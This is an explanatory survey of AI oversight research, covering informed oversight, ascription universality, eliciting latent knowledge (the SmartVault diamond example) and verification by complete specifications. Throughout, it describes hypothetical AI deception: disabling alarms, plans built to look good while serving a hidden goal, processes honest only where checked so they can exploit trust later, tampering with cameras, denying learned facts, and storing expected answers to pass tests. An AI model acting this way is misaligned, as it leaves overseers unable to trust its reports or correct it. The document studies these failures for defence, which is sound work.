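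An overseer can sometimes deter unacceptable actions with only partial knowledge. Christiano had asked how an overseer could penalize an action that is unacceptable for reasons she doesn't understand. In his work on "improbable oversight", Saunders proposed a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks, an idea he took from Jeremy Bentham's writing on punishment. If a forbidden action earns a reward of 1 when it goes unnoticed, and the overseer notices it with probability *p*, the agent loses on average only if the penalty is larger than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 when *p* = 1/100. No penalty works when *p* = 0, so the overseer needs at least some chance of learning what the agent knows.

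Informed oversight also doesn't protect against faults in the overseer's own evaluation, such as bugs in her code or situations she can't handle. Dai expected that training an agent hard enough to look good would reliably trigger such faults. An objection in a separate discussion was that the agent itself might know nothing about the fault. A line of thought on some unrelated topic might happen to earn very high ratings, and training would reinforce it. An overseer who knew everything the agent knew would then find no plan to deceive her. One answer was that training changes a model gradually, so an overseer who checks at every stage should notice the fault developing. This assumes that future training methods will also be gradual, which Dai doubted.

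### What the looser standard loses

If the overseer rates an action by its results, the agent can earn a high rating by disabling the alarms that would warn her of problems. Rating the action by what she expects it to do prevents this, but the agent can still benefit from proposals that mislead her beforehand or from false precedents.

**Protection against hidden knowledge.** Results can mislead even if nobody has tampered with them. Suppose the new filter rules ran for a quiet month and every alarm worked. The agent may know that the rules will fail at the end of the quarter, when traffic triples. The overseer's evidence is accurate, but it leaves out a fact that would change her decision.

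Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he hopes the process "preserves alignment" from one round to the next while keeping the overseer smarter than the AI in training. The argument is inductive. Suppose the current model is trying to help. Then a person working with copies of it makes an overseer who is also trying to help. If this overseer knows whatever the next model knows about its proposals, the next model can't do better by proposing something it knows to be harmful. Training therefore favours a helpful model, whose copies can assist the overseer in the following round. The argument fails under outcome-based endorsement, because the overseer may not know what the model knows, and the model may earn its ratings with actions that it knows only look good. Its copies then help to rate its successor, so a flaw from one round can affect the judgement in every later one.

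The argument also assumes that training finds the model that would get the best ratings, which isn't guaranteed. Another participant in the discussion described an agent with a malicious goal that searches for plans that serve the goal, look good to the overseer and come with a normal explanation. Low ratings for confusing actions don't stop it, because its plans aren't confusing. Dai objected that further training should move towards a similar agent that puts more weight on looking good and less on the malicious goal, until the goal disappears. The reply was that this holds in theory, but reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it in practice. For cases like this, Christiano looks to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably and train it not to. He thinks this also requires informed oversight, since someone has to recognize the unacceptable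 behaviour.

### How much the overseer may look at

The overseer can also go wrong because of what she reads. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) discusses this problem and distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's essays tended to confuse.

A *high-bandwidth* overseer is a person who gets between 15 minutes and a day for a task and can look at as much of it as time allows. Saunders thought some version of this could be built immediately, and it lets the overseer use common sense. But some inputs may corrupt whoever reads them, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A corrupted copy of the overseer can pass the attack on to others, and the risk grows with the number of copies. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of meeting such an input, the chance that at least one of a million copies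 would meet one is about 63%.

A *low-bandwidth* overseer sees only tiny pieces of a problem, from a limited set of possible inputs, and passes other information along without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> inputs would probably be safe and one of 10<sup>30</sup> probably unsafe. Saunders calculated that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this range runs from two-word phrases to seven-word phrases. For a coarse grey image, it runs from 6 to 24 pixels. With so few inputs, developers could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table, which they could check for weaknesses. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a very large number of lookup tables could together do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight can do it.

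A low-bandwidth overseer can't use much of her tacit knowledge. People understand a sentence or a picture partly through skills they can't put into words, and they use those skills when they see the whole thing. Without them, she may translate sentences worse than an ordinary person would. Christiano accepted this loss and suggested that the system could learn to use information from human translators safely. Saunders thought the loss changed the method itself, because people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that instead of learning to reason from people.

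Saunders warned that, though it seems natural, splitting "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best by those values?" yields an action optimized for an approximate model of the user's values, which may be wrong. A high-bandwidth overseer might notice the mistake, but a low-bandwidth one depends on someone having chosen a better split beforehand.

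Low-bandwidth oversight makes every step explicit, but no participant sees enough to understand the whole. It also makes the first premise of the dilemma harder to reject, since an overseer who can't use her own intuitions will miss more of the actions that work. Saunders said he became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood that it probably relied on low-bandwidth oversight. He still saw a use for high-bandwidth oversight, perhaps for limited tasks and a limited time, and reported that Christiano thought other safeguards on the final agent might make it secure.

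### Paying for a better overseer

A better-informed overseer requires more computation. If she consults ten copies of the current model before each rating, the rating takes at least ten times as much computation as the action being rated. Dai asked why this wouldn't make the method uncompetitive, since other developers can use reward functions that need little computation. Christiano answered that the extra computation is manageable if the overseer rates few enough actions.

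If the agent (its *policy*, in the language of reinforcement learning) uses one unit of computation per action, each rating takes *k* units, and the overseer rates a fraction *f* of the actions, then training takes an average of 1 + *kf* units per action. With *k* = 10, training takes 11 units per action instead of 1 if the overseer rates every action, 2 if she rates one in ten, and 1.1 if she rates one in a hundred. She uses as much computation as the policy when she rates one action in ten, and less when she rates fewer.

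The agent then has to learn from many actions that nobody rated. Christiano proposes *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent gets its reward on only some of its attempts and must also learn from the rest. The agent must also not know in advance which actions the overseer will rate, or it could behave well only on those.

Dai asked whether this would compete with ordinary reinforcement learning, and his second worry was about the compute an agent needs to choose an action. An agent trained on a simple reward may learn an accurate internal model of it and use the model to compare many possible actions before choosing one. A model of a complicated overseer takes more compute to run. If it takes ten times as much, an agent that could have compared 1,000 actions can compare only 100, however few ratings it received in training. Christiano's arithmetic accounts for the overseer's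 work but not for this extra compute. He pointed out that a tenfold slowdown could still be small next to the loss from giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

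## Theory of an overseer that knows what the agent knows

An overseer who rejects every action she doesn't understand makes her agent less useful, and if she approves whatever works, the agent can mislead her. An overseer who knew everything the agent knows about an action could avoid both problems. Showing that such an overseer is possible first requires defining what a computer program "knows" and what it takes to know more than the program does. Christiano tried to do this in *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), which gave a preliminary definition of a property he called *ascription universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. He hoped that HCH, an idealized tree of people who delegate questions to each other, might have it.

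### What a program believes

Christiano compares the overseer's beliefs with those of the program under supervision, so he needs a way to ascribe beliefs to each. This is easy for the overseer, *A*, because people can ask it questions. If *A* answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), that counts as its belief. This method would fail for someone who spoke only Spanish or who lied, but Christiano needs it only for a system that people use by asking it questions.

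The supervised program, *C*, may not answer questions. A chess program only outputs moves, but an observer can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense. An observer can also look at how the output depends on facts. If a program prints 1 for a number and would have printed 0 had the number been composite, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime. Christiano wasn't sure anyone could make this precise, because a prime number couldn't have been composite.

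Different methods ascribe different beliefs to the same program. Someone who assumes the chess program is trying to play like a person will infer beliefs about people instead of beliefs about winning. Christiano requires *A* to be better informed than *C* under every reasonable method. Roughly, a method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard computation itself. For example, a program that always prints "yes" will do so when asked whether 7,919 is prime, but an observer who credits it with knowing the answer has done the arithmetic herself. Christiano calls the vagueness of "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition.

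### What it means to be better informed

No reasoner can meet the obvious definition of being better informed, which is having a more accurate estimate of everything. Suppose a die shows 2, and someone learns only that the number is even. This true information raises her estimate of the chance that the number is four or more from 1/2 to 2/3, which is further from the truth.

Christiano asks instead whose estimates a third party would trust. In his definition, the beliefs 𝔼¹ *dominate* the beliefs 𝔼² if this equation holds for every *X* and every Φ:

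𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

- *X* is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as 1 if an intruder copies the company's database this quarter and 0 if nobody does.
- 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are the two sets of beliefs, and each contains a best estimate of every quantity. If 𝔼¹[*X*] = 0.2, the first reasoner gives the theft a 20% chance.
- 𝔼 without a number stands for the beliefs of the observer who is comparing the two reasoners.
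- Φ is any "nice" statement about the two sets of beliefs. Roughly, it has to be simple to define, and if it is true, a finite number of approximate estimates must be enough to confirm it.
- The vertical bar means "given that".

Whatever the two reasoners' estimates are, an observer who learns both expects *X* to equal the first reasoner's estimate on average. Suppose the security team puts the chance of a theft at 20% and the agent puts it at 90%. If the team dominates the agent, an observer who hears both figures still puts the chance at 20%. If the agent's figure would raise her estimate to 60%, she thinks the agent has information the team has missed, and the team doesn't dominate it.

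Dominance also depends on how a reasoner reached its estimates. If one program works out an answer and another has the same answer written into its code as a guess, an observer may reasonably trust only the first.

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because larger computations can always know more. So Christiano defines a family of overseers, *A*[*C*], whose resources grow with the program *C* they supervise. In the idealized version, *A*[*C*] depends only on *C*'s complexity, while in the practical version it can also use *C* as a hint. For example, *A*[*C*] might be a debate between AIs that, throughout the training of the neural network they are discussing, share its internal values. The family is ascription universal if, for every *C*, the beliefs *A*[*C*] states dominate all the beliefs any reasonable method ascribes to *C*.

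Christiano wanted *A*[*C*] to be only slightly more powerful than *C*. He aimed for a version of HCH with a budget of *kn* to dominate one with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k*. With *k* = 3, an agent that uses a billion steps needs an overseer with three billion. He did not think any of the practical versions he listed would be universal without further mechanisms.

### Why such an overseer would be enough

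Let *U*(*a*) be how good action *a* really is, and suppose the overseer rewards each action with her estimate, 𝔼ᴬ[*U*(*a*)]. The agent chooses action *a* over action *b* because the reward is higher. Let *D* = *U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*) be the difference in real value. The overseer's estimate of *D* is then above zero.

Now suppose the agent believes that *a* is the worse action, so its estimate of *D* is below zero. Let Φ be the statement "the overseer's estimate of *D* is positive and the agent's is negative". If the overseer dominates the agent, the equation gives

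𝔼[*D* | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[*D*] | Φ] > 0,

because the right-hand side is an average of positive numbers. An observer who knows about the disagreement still expects *a* to be better. In the case of the disabled alarm, the agent's belief that it has disabled the alarm is well founded, and an observer who heard of it would change her mind about the action. A universal overseer must therefore already take it into account, and she gives the action a low rating.

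This conclusion describes what an observer should expect and doesn't guarantee that the overseer is right. Christiano accepted that *C* will sometimes trick *A* by luck, when *C* makes an assumption that *A* considers silly but that turns out to be true. Someone who searches through enough computations may find one that gets lucky this way, so Christiano applies the definition to the whole search as a single computation.

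In *nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger pointed to a related gap in the definition. A training process might search for ways to deceive the overseer and then store the result in the finished model, as a lookup table stores answers. Nobody would ascribe the search to the model itself, so an overseer could dominate the model and still miss the deception. He concluded that the definition has to count the beliefs of the systems that helped create the model.

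The definition also depends heavily on who the observer is. If 𝔼 includes a fact, a universal overseer has to know that fact too. Dai pointed out that the definition then fails trivially if *X* is a random number the observer has just thought of. He suggested requiring only that, once the observer knows the overseer's estimate, information about both reasoners' beliefs shouldn't improve her own. Christiano gave a counterexample in which the observer knows which of two servers she will use tomorrow and the overseer doesn't, but the overseer and the agent both know how reliable each server is. When the observer asks about "the server I will use tomorrow", the overseer can only average over the two. The observer can improve on that average if she hears the estimate for each server, so Dai's version fails as well. Christiano said he would like a definition that doesn't require the overseer to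 know what the observer knows, but he didn't have one.

### Trusting a method because it works

A universal overseer doesn't have to understand every method she relies on. In a reply to Dai, Christiano said that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". She has a further duty only when the intuition reflects facts that can't be tested on the historical data that led her to trust it.

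Linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data such as the cost of past break-ins against company size, is Christiano's example of a method with no such hidden facts. Fitting the formula is much easier than designing a good one by hand, and Christiano thought the result probably contains no facts its user doesn't know. An overseer can approve its predictions because they have been accurate. She has to know what facts a model has learned, which Christiano considers a narrower requirement than fully understanding what the model is doing.

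Alex Zhu raised the harder case of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct, but he often couldn't say how he had found them. In one puzzle, a street has houses numbered from 1 to *n*, and the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. For *n* between 50 and 500, the answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the problem for streets of every length. He said the answer had simply come to his mind.

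Zhu agreed that people who split problems into explicit steps could check Ramanujan's results, but he doubted that they could reproduce the intuitions behind them. He thought HCH would have to reproduce those intuitions to be universal. On Christiano's account, the overseer can rely on the record if the intuitions only produce theorems that others can prove. If the same intuitions also suggest facts that nobody can verify, and the proved theorems are a reason to believe those facts, a universal overseer has to know them.

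Christiano's overseer can sometimes learn what the agent knows by treating a process's reliability as a hypothesis. The hypothesis that the process outputs true statements explains a good record and also covers statements that nobody can check. The hypothesis that it outputs true statements only where someone can check explains the record equally well. The overseer trusts the process on a new statement if she considered the first, simpler hypothesis more likely before seeing the record.

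To see how far this goes, suppose a process has passed 100 checks. Before the checks, the overseer gave these illustrative probabilities to three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of passing 100 checks | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process is always right | 0.90 | 1 | 0.978 |
| It is right only where someone checks | 0.02 | 1 | 0.022 |
| It is wrong 5% of the time | 0.08 | 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006 | 0.0005 |

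The checks almost rule out the careless process, but the odds between the first two hypotheses stay at 45 to 1 however many checks succeed, because both predict a perfect record. The overseer's confidence that the process is honest where she can't look comes almost entirely from what she believed before the checks.

Dai thought this was unsafe. He said the probability of selective honesty might end up near 50%, and that in an iterated scheme the overseer has to rely on such probabilities many times. Even at the 2.2% in the table, if she depended on 100 processes with independent risks, the chance that at least one was right only where checked would be about 89%.

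Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He also replied that a process that is right only where someone checks is probably not catastrophic unless it optimizes to make the system fail. A forecaster that learned from daytime traffic may be unreliable at night, but its errors will do ordinary damage. A process that gives true answers to earn trust, so that it can exploit that trust later, will make its errors where they do the most harm. Christiano's reply doesn't help the overseer tell these two apart, since both can have a perfect record. He agreed that the overseer has to know what is going on inside a process like the second to dominate it.

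### A forecaster without an explanation

Christiano's essay considers programs that search for a method that predicts past events well, then apply it to new questions. Some of these methods are easy to follow. If a method makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes twitch more when he lies", the overseer can make the same deductions, see that they fit the record and conclude that the rules are probably true.

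Other methods produce knowledge that must be translated for the overseer. For example, a program might predict events in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer needs what Christiano calls a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that connects patterns of atoms to statements about Alice and Bob. The overseer could search for a rule that explains things she already knows about them. Christiano hoped this search would be about as hard as finding the simulation.

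His most difficult example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will go up by filling in a square table of numbers. Each row and the column with the same number stand for the same uncertain property of the world. Row 0 might be "the market rises today", row 1 "interest rates fall" and row 2 "a large bank is hiding losses". Each entry stands for the probability that its row's property and its column's property are both true, so the entry in row 0 and column 0 is the probability that the market rises today.

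The table must obey certain constraints. For example, if the rate cut is certain, the probability of "rates fall and a bank is hiding losses" must equal the probability that a bank is hiding losses. Among the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest log determinant, which is roughly the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond them. It then outputs the entry for row 0 and column 0.

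An overseer can check the market forecasts against history, but she can't do that with the entry about the bank. If the program forecasts well because its table describes the world, the table contains information about hidden losses that she doesn't have.

There is an argument for why this method should work, but Christiano doesn't think a universal overseer can count on having it. The argument may be much harder to find than the method, and a version that people could follow may be much longer than the method. He also expects that some good methods have no clean argument for them. He chose the table because a human judge could easily lack the argument for it, which makes it a useful stand-in for cases where no argument exists.

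Christiano thought the overseer might still learn to trust the rest of the table from its success. She would compare two explanations. One is that the recipe just happens to produce good forecasts when someone applies these constraints. The other is that the world really tends to fit tables like this, with row 2 meaning what it seems to mean. The second explains both the constraints and the good forecasts, so it may be simpler overall and deserve more belief. He called this speculative and had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply to it.

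Christiano was less worried about methods that a program designs by reasoning. If the overseer already understands the program, and it has good reasons to expect its new method to work, she can learn those reasons from the program.

### Cost and meaning

Dai's main objection was that the overseer might need too much computation. In a comment on Zhu's post, he guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer an AI that reasoned like Ramanujan to work out how and why it succeeds. He thought the computation needed could easily grow faster than linearly with the size of the AI, or even faster than any fixed power of that size. If the overseer needed only three times as much computation as the agent, oversight would probably be practical. If it needed the square of the agent's computation, supervising a program of a million steps would take a trillion steps. The overseer might also need new theory,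 such as a good account of how to reason under uncertainty about logical facts.

He added that an overseer who understands everything the model does, while training adjusts it a little at a time, is "essentially manually programming" it. He doubted that such a method could compete with ordinary machine learning. Another commenter replied that, for at least one use of the theory, a less demanding rule might be enough: the overseer could mark any computation she can't understand within a fixed budget as problematic. This would limit her work, but she would again reject some actions that work.

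Christiano's linear regression example answers part of Dai's objection, since a person can know everything a regression has learned without doing the fitting by hand. But a regression stores what it has learned in a few coefficients that anyone can read. Nobody has shown that an overseer can as easily find out what a large neural network has learned.

Stuart Armstrong objected to ascription itself. In his comment on Christiano's essay, he compared it to working out an agent's preferences from its behaviour, which he had shown to be impossible in general, even for an observer who favours simple explanations. Suppose a program says that a vault is safe. It may believe this and be honest, or believe the opposite and be lying. Its output fits both accounts, so an observer has to add assumptions about how the program falls short of perfect rationality, and those assumptions settle what it "believes".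 Armstrong thought it would be more accurate to talk about *prescribing* beliefs rather than ascribing them.

Christiano told another commenter that he wasn't assuming there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. He counts every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the system, and adding arbitrary ones does no harm, because an observer has no reason to trust beliefs that someone made up. So he doesn't need to identify what the system really believes, but he still has to say which ascriptions are reasonable.

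The difficulty arises even for simple questions. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that what an agent knows about a question depends on whether it has a fast method for some wider class of questions and recognizes that this one belongs to the class. A child who understands that the order of addition doesn't matter can confirm that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for any two numbers without adding them. But the same question can belong to very different classes, so an observer has to choose one to say what the child knows.

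### The diamond in the vault

By 2021, Christiano was working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on a narrower version of the problem, in which the AI only has to answer straightforward questions that have unambiguous answers it already knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an AI-run building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A search then tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

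Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. The predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. Getting this information out of the model is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

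The owner needs very little understanding here because she relies on the AI's foresight to judge the plan. If the AI honestly says that the diamond would be gone, she can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would happen. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, Cotra said that the thief's technology could be beyond human comprehension, as long as people could understand the outcome.

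The obvious approach is to train a second part of the model, the reporter, on questions that people can answer with confidence. In simple cases, people can tell whether the diamond is still there, so they can grade the reporter's answers. The trainers then hope that the reporter will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, as they do on every training question. They disagree only when a plan fools people, which is when the owner needs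 the answer. If people mislabel some training answers, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues considered adding more cameras, but they thought this might fail against a capable enough AI, and they didn't want a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own systems. They also considered avoiding AI systems that choose plans people can't follow, but wrote that if such systems work very well, there may be strong incentives to build them, and someone may deploy them despite the risk. They looked for a training method that would work in the worst case, and tested each idea by trying to describe a situation in which it would produce a human simulator. In December 2021, they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress or learn why the problem is hard.

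### What has become of the problem

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced a competition for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, saying it could still find a counterexample to every training strategy it had considered. ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. None of the winning ideas solved the problem.

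Several proposals tried to detect a human simulator by testing whether the reporter helps predict human judgements, on the theory that only a reporter containing a model of people would help. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. Training might produce a human simulator that gives the answers a person would give, but whose workings are too scrambled to help with other predictions about people. Unscrambling it might take more work than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case the test couldn't distinguish it from a direct translator.

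In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) next proposed asking whether the diamond appears on camera "for the normal reason". Normally, the picture stays the same because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief built an object that reflects light in the same way. An explanation of the normal cases wouldn't cover the theft, so a program that had the explanation could flag it, even if no person understood either the explanation or the theft. ARC hoped to express such explanations as heuristic arguments, which are like proofs but less strict. It said there was a good chance that finding them for real models would be impossible.

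Experiments have since tested easier versions of the problem. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained language models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor tried to uncover the secret using various techniques. The best ones supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model finish it. This shows that a model's denial doesn't always hide what it has learned. But the experimenters had planted the secrets, and each was easy to put into words. The predictor in the vault might represent tampering in a form that nobody knows how to translate.

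*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes how a person's feedback would no longer be ambiguous about which behaviour is better if she could use a linear map from the model's concepts to her own. The result assumes that she has such a map, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding one.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) aims to use the hidden knowledge without translating it. During training, it tells the model how good the current evaluation is, from weak to strong. In deployment, it asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. The paper cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal states contain signals related to truth. It concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. As with the vault, the risk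 is that a model learns what a stronger evaluator would notice instead of what is true.

The formal theory has also shifted towards what the AI has learned. Much of the formal work on scalable oversight assumes that the AI's advantage lies in computing answers that people can check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage probably comes more from learning facts about the world that people haven't learned, and that theorists should focus on learning. Christiano had raised the same difficulty when he told Dai that an overseer's explicit methods might miss what gradient descent finds in the data. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception, which have public benchmarks.

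## Theory of checking results: complete specifications and open-world actions

An overseer can ignore what an agent knows if none of it could change her verdict. This is true when she has a *complete specification*, a check that a result passes only if it has every property she cares about. The dilemma from the exchange between Dai and Christiano then goes away, because no bad result can pass her check. She can accept a result even if the agent found it by luck, by a search nobody could follow, or while hoping to do harm.

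Factoring is a familiar example. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the primes back. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. When checking is that much easier than finding, the unreliability of AI systems matters much less. In this case, the overseer can detect a wrong answer with one multiplication and ask for another.

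### Sixty-four equations

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, *A* and *B*, finds each entry of the answer, *C*, by adding two products. One entry, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Four entries with two products each make eight multiplications. Now suppose an AI system offers a method that needs only seven and gives no reason why it works. (Volker Strassen found the first such method in 1969.)

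Any such method has the same form. It computes seven products, each of them a weighted sum of entries of *A* times a weighted sum of entries of *B*. Each entry of *C* is then a weighted sum of the seven products. In Strassen's method, two of the products are m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, and c₁₂ is m₃ + m₅. Multiplied out, this is

a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the ordinary formula.

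To check a whole method, the overseer does the same for every term. Four entries of *A* and four of *B* give 16 possible products, and each of the 16 must appear with the right weight in each of the four entries of *C*. That makes 4 × 16 = 64 equations. If *u*, *v* and *w* are the weights that the method gives to the entries of *A*, *B* and *C* in its product number *r*, the equations are

Σᵣ uᵣ(i,j) · vᵣ(k,l) · wᵣ(p,q) = 1 if i = p, j = k and l = q, and 0 otherwise.

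The right-hand side is 1 in eight of them and 0 in the other 56.

If all 64 equations hold, the method agrees with the ordinary formula for every pair of matrices. If one fails, the overseer can construct a pair that the method gets wrong by putting a 1 in the entry of *A* and the entry of *B* that the equation concerns and 0 everywhere else. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Finding methods with few multiplications is hard enough that DeepMind built a system, AlphaTensor, to search for them.

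An overseer who accepts a method this way judges it by a tested result. She may have no idea how anyone could have thought of it, but foreseeing or understanding the method would not make her more certain that its answers are right.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Few claims reduce to a short list of equations, but a formal proof checker such as Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language. The author, human or AI, writes the proof as a chain of steps, each of which must follow from axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts them all, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the proof is a million lines long and nobody has read it. This guarantee depends on the kernel having no relevant bug and on the axioms being acceptable.

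People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. If an overseer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. She also has to require that the output contain exactly the items of the input. Other mistakes are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic may mean something else. A theorem can also be true because nothing meets its conditions, such as "every even prime greater than two is a perfect square."

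If the agent writes the formal statement as well as the proof, a slightly wrong statement may be much easier to prove than the right one, and training that rewards accepted proofs will favour the wrong one. The overseer then has to read the statement carefully, but it may be only ten lines long when the proof is ten thousand.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) objected to program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, before proof checkers were common. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because other people read it, discuss it and use it, and that nobody will do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Proof checkers have removed much of this problem, since a machine can check steps that no one wants to read. But the objection still applies to specifications, because a proof checker can't check whether a specification describes what the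 customer wanted. People have to judge that by reading it, and a specification of several hundred pages may get as few careful readers as the proofs would have had.

Theory also supports the idea that checking a claim about a program is easier than coming up with one. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares a tool that finds true statements about a program with one that only checks statements it is given, and proves a precise version of the common belief that finding them is harder. It also proves a form of Rice's theorem for both tasks. Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that always answers correctly whether a program has some interesting kind of behaviour. An automatic checker that never approves a false statement must therefore fail to confirm some true ones, unless it is given help, such as a proof.

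### How a specification becomes incomplete

A method that satisfies the 64 equations gives the right output, but the equations don't cover how long it takes. Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs four, so it can be slower on small matrices. An overseer who cares how fast a method runs can add speed to her list and time the method on her own machines. Her check then includes a measurement, which may not hold for chips or matrix sizes she didn't try.

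Tests of ordinary code can usually check only a sample of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Sixteen test multiplications are enough to check a method for multiplying 2×2 matrices, because the method has a fixed form that lets those sixteen results determine all the others. Most programs have no such form, so they can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. A program can also pass by storing the expected answers, which is one of several ways coding agents have exploited weak tests.

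A proof could cover all inputs if the overseer could state what the program should do. A comment under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes someone who outsources part of an app and receives a large piece of C code. Specifying what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and a software security expert would still be suspicious of the verifier's assumptions.

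With a physical design, the overseer may leave a whole property out of the specification. Wentworth and Christiano argued at length about one example, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows cold air into the room and hot air out of the window, but the air it blows out comes from the room, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who tests the machine by putting a hand in front of it feels cold air, and repeating the test on a hundred more days wouldn't help, because it measures the wrong thing. The leak is easy to measure once someone points it out, but nothing in the original test shows that a property is missing.

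Business and security decisions have all these gaps and more. The effect of the four hundred filter rules depends on what intruders try once they notice them, how office staff get around the delays, and what happens when payroll runs at the end of the quarter. A test copy of the network doesn't include the intruders or the staff. The head of security may also be unable to say how much lost business she would accept for a given cut in risk. Changes like this are *open-world actions*, whose relevant consequences nobody can list or test in advance.

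Waiting for results doesn't always help either. In another example under Wentworth's post, a company's product works only if each of 100 workers does his part correctly. When the product fails, the worker who built one connector still can't tell whether he did his job, since finding the faulty part would be an expensive project of its own. A result that arrives this late and depends on so many people's work is a poor training signal, and if the decision involved security, the company may not be able to undo the damage.

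### Selection among the candidates that pass

How much an incomplete check matters depends on *g*, the share of an agent's candidates that are good, and *b*, the share that are bad but pass the check. If every good candidate passes, bad ones make up *b*/(*g* + *b*) of those that pass.

| Good candidates | Bad candidates that pass | Bad share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 0% |
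| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 | 2% |

In the second row, 100 good candidates and 10 bad ones pass out of 100,000, so 10 of the 110 that the overseer accepts are bad, even though the check rejected about 99.99% of the bad candidates. In the third row, optimization has raised the number of bad candidates that pass to 200, so two thirds of what she accepts is bad. This happens if the agent trains against the check or searches for whatever scores best on it, because bad candidates that pass earn the same reward as good ones.

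The first row shows that a complete specification is different in kind, because with *b* = 0 any amount of optimization against the check is harmless, and a low rate of good candidates only makes the search take longer. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes a related point about AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system that searches for solutions to open problems. Overfitting to one problem is a fault in ordinary machine learning, but it does no harm here because that problem is the only one anyone wants solved.

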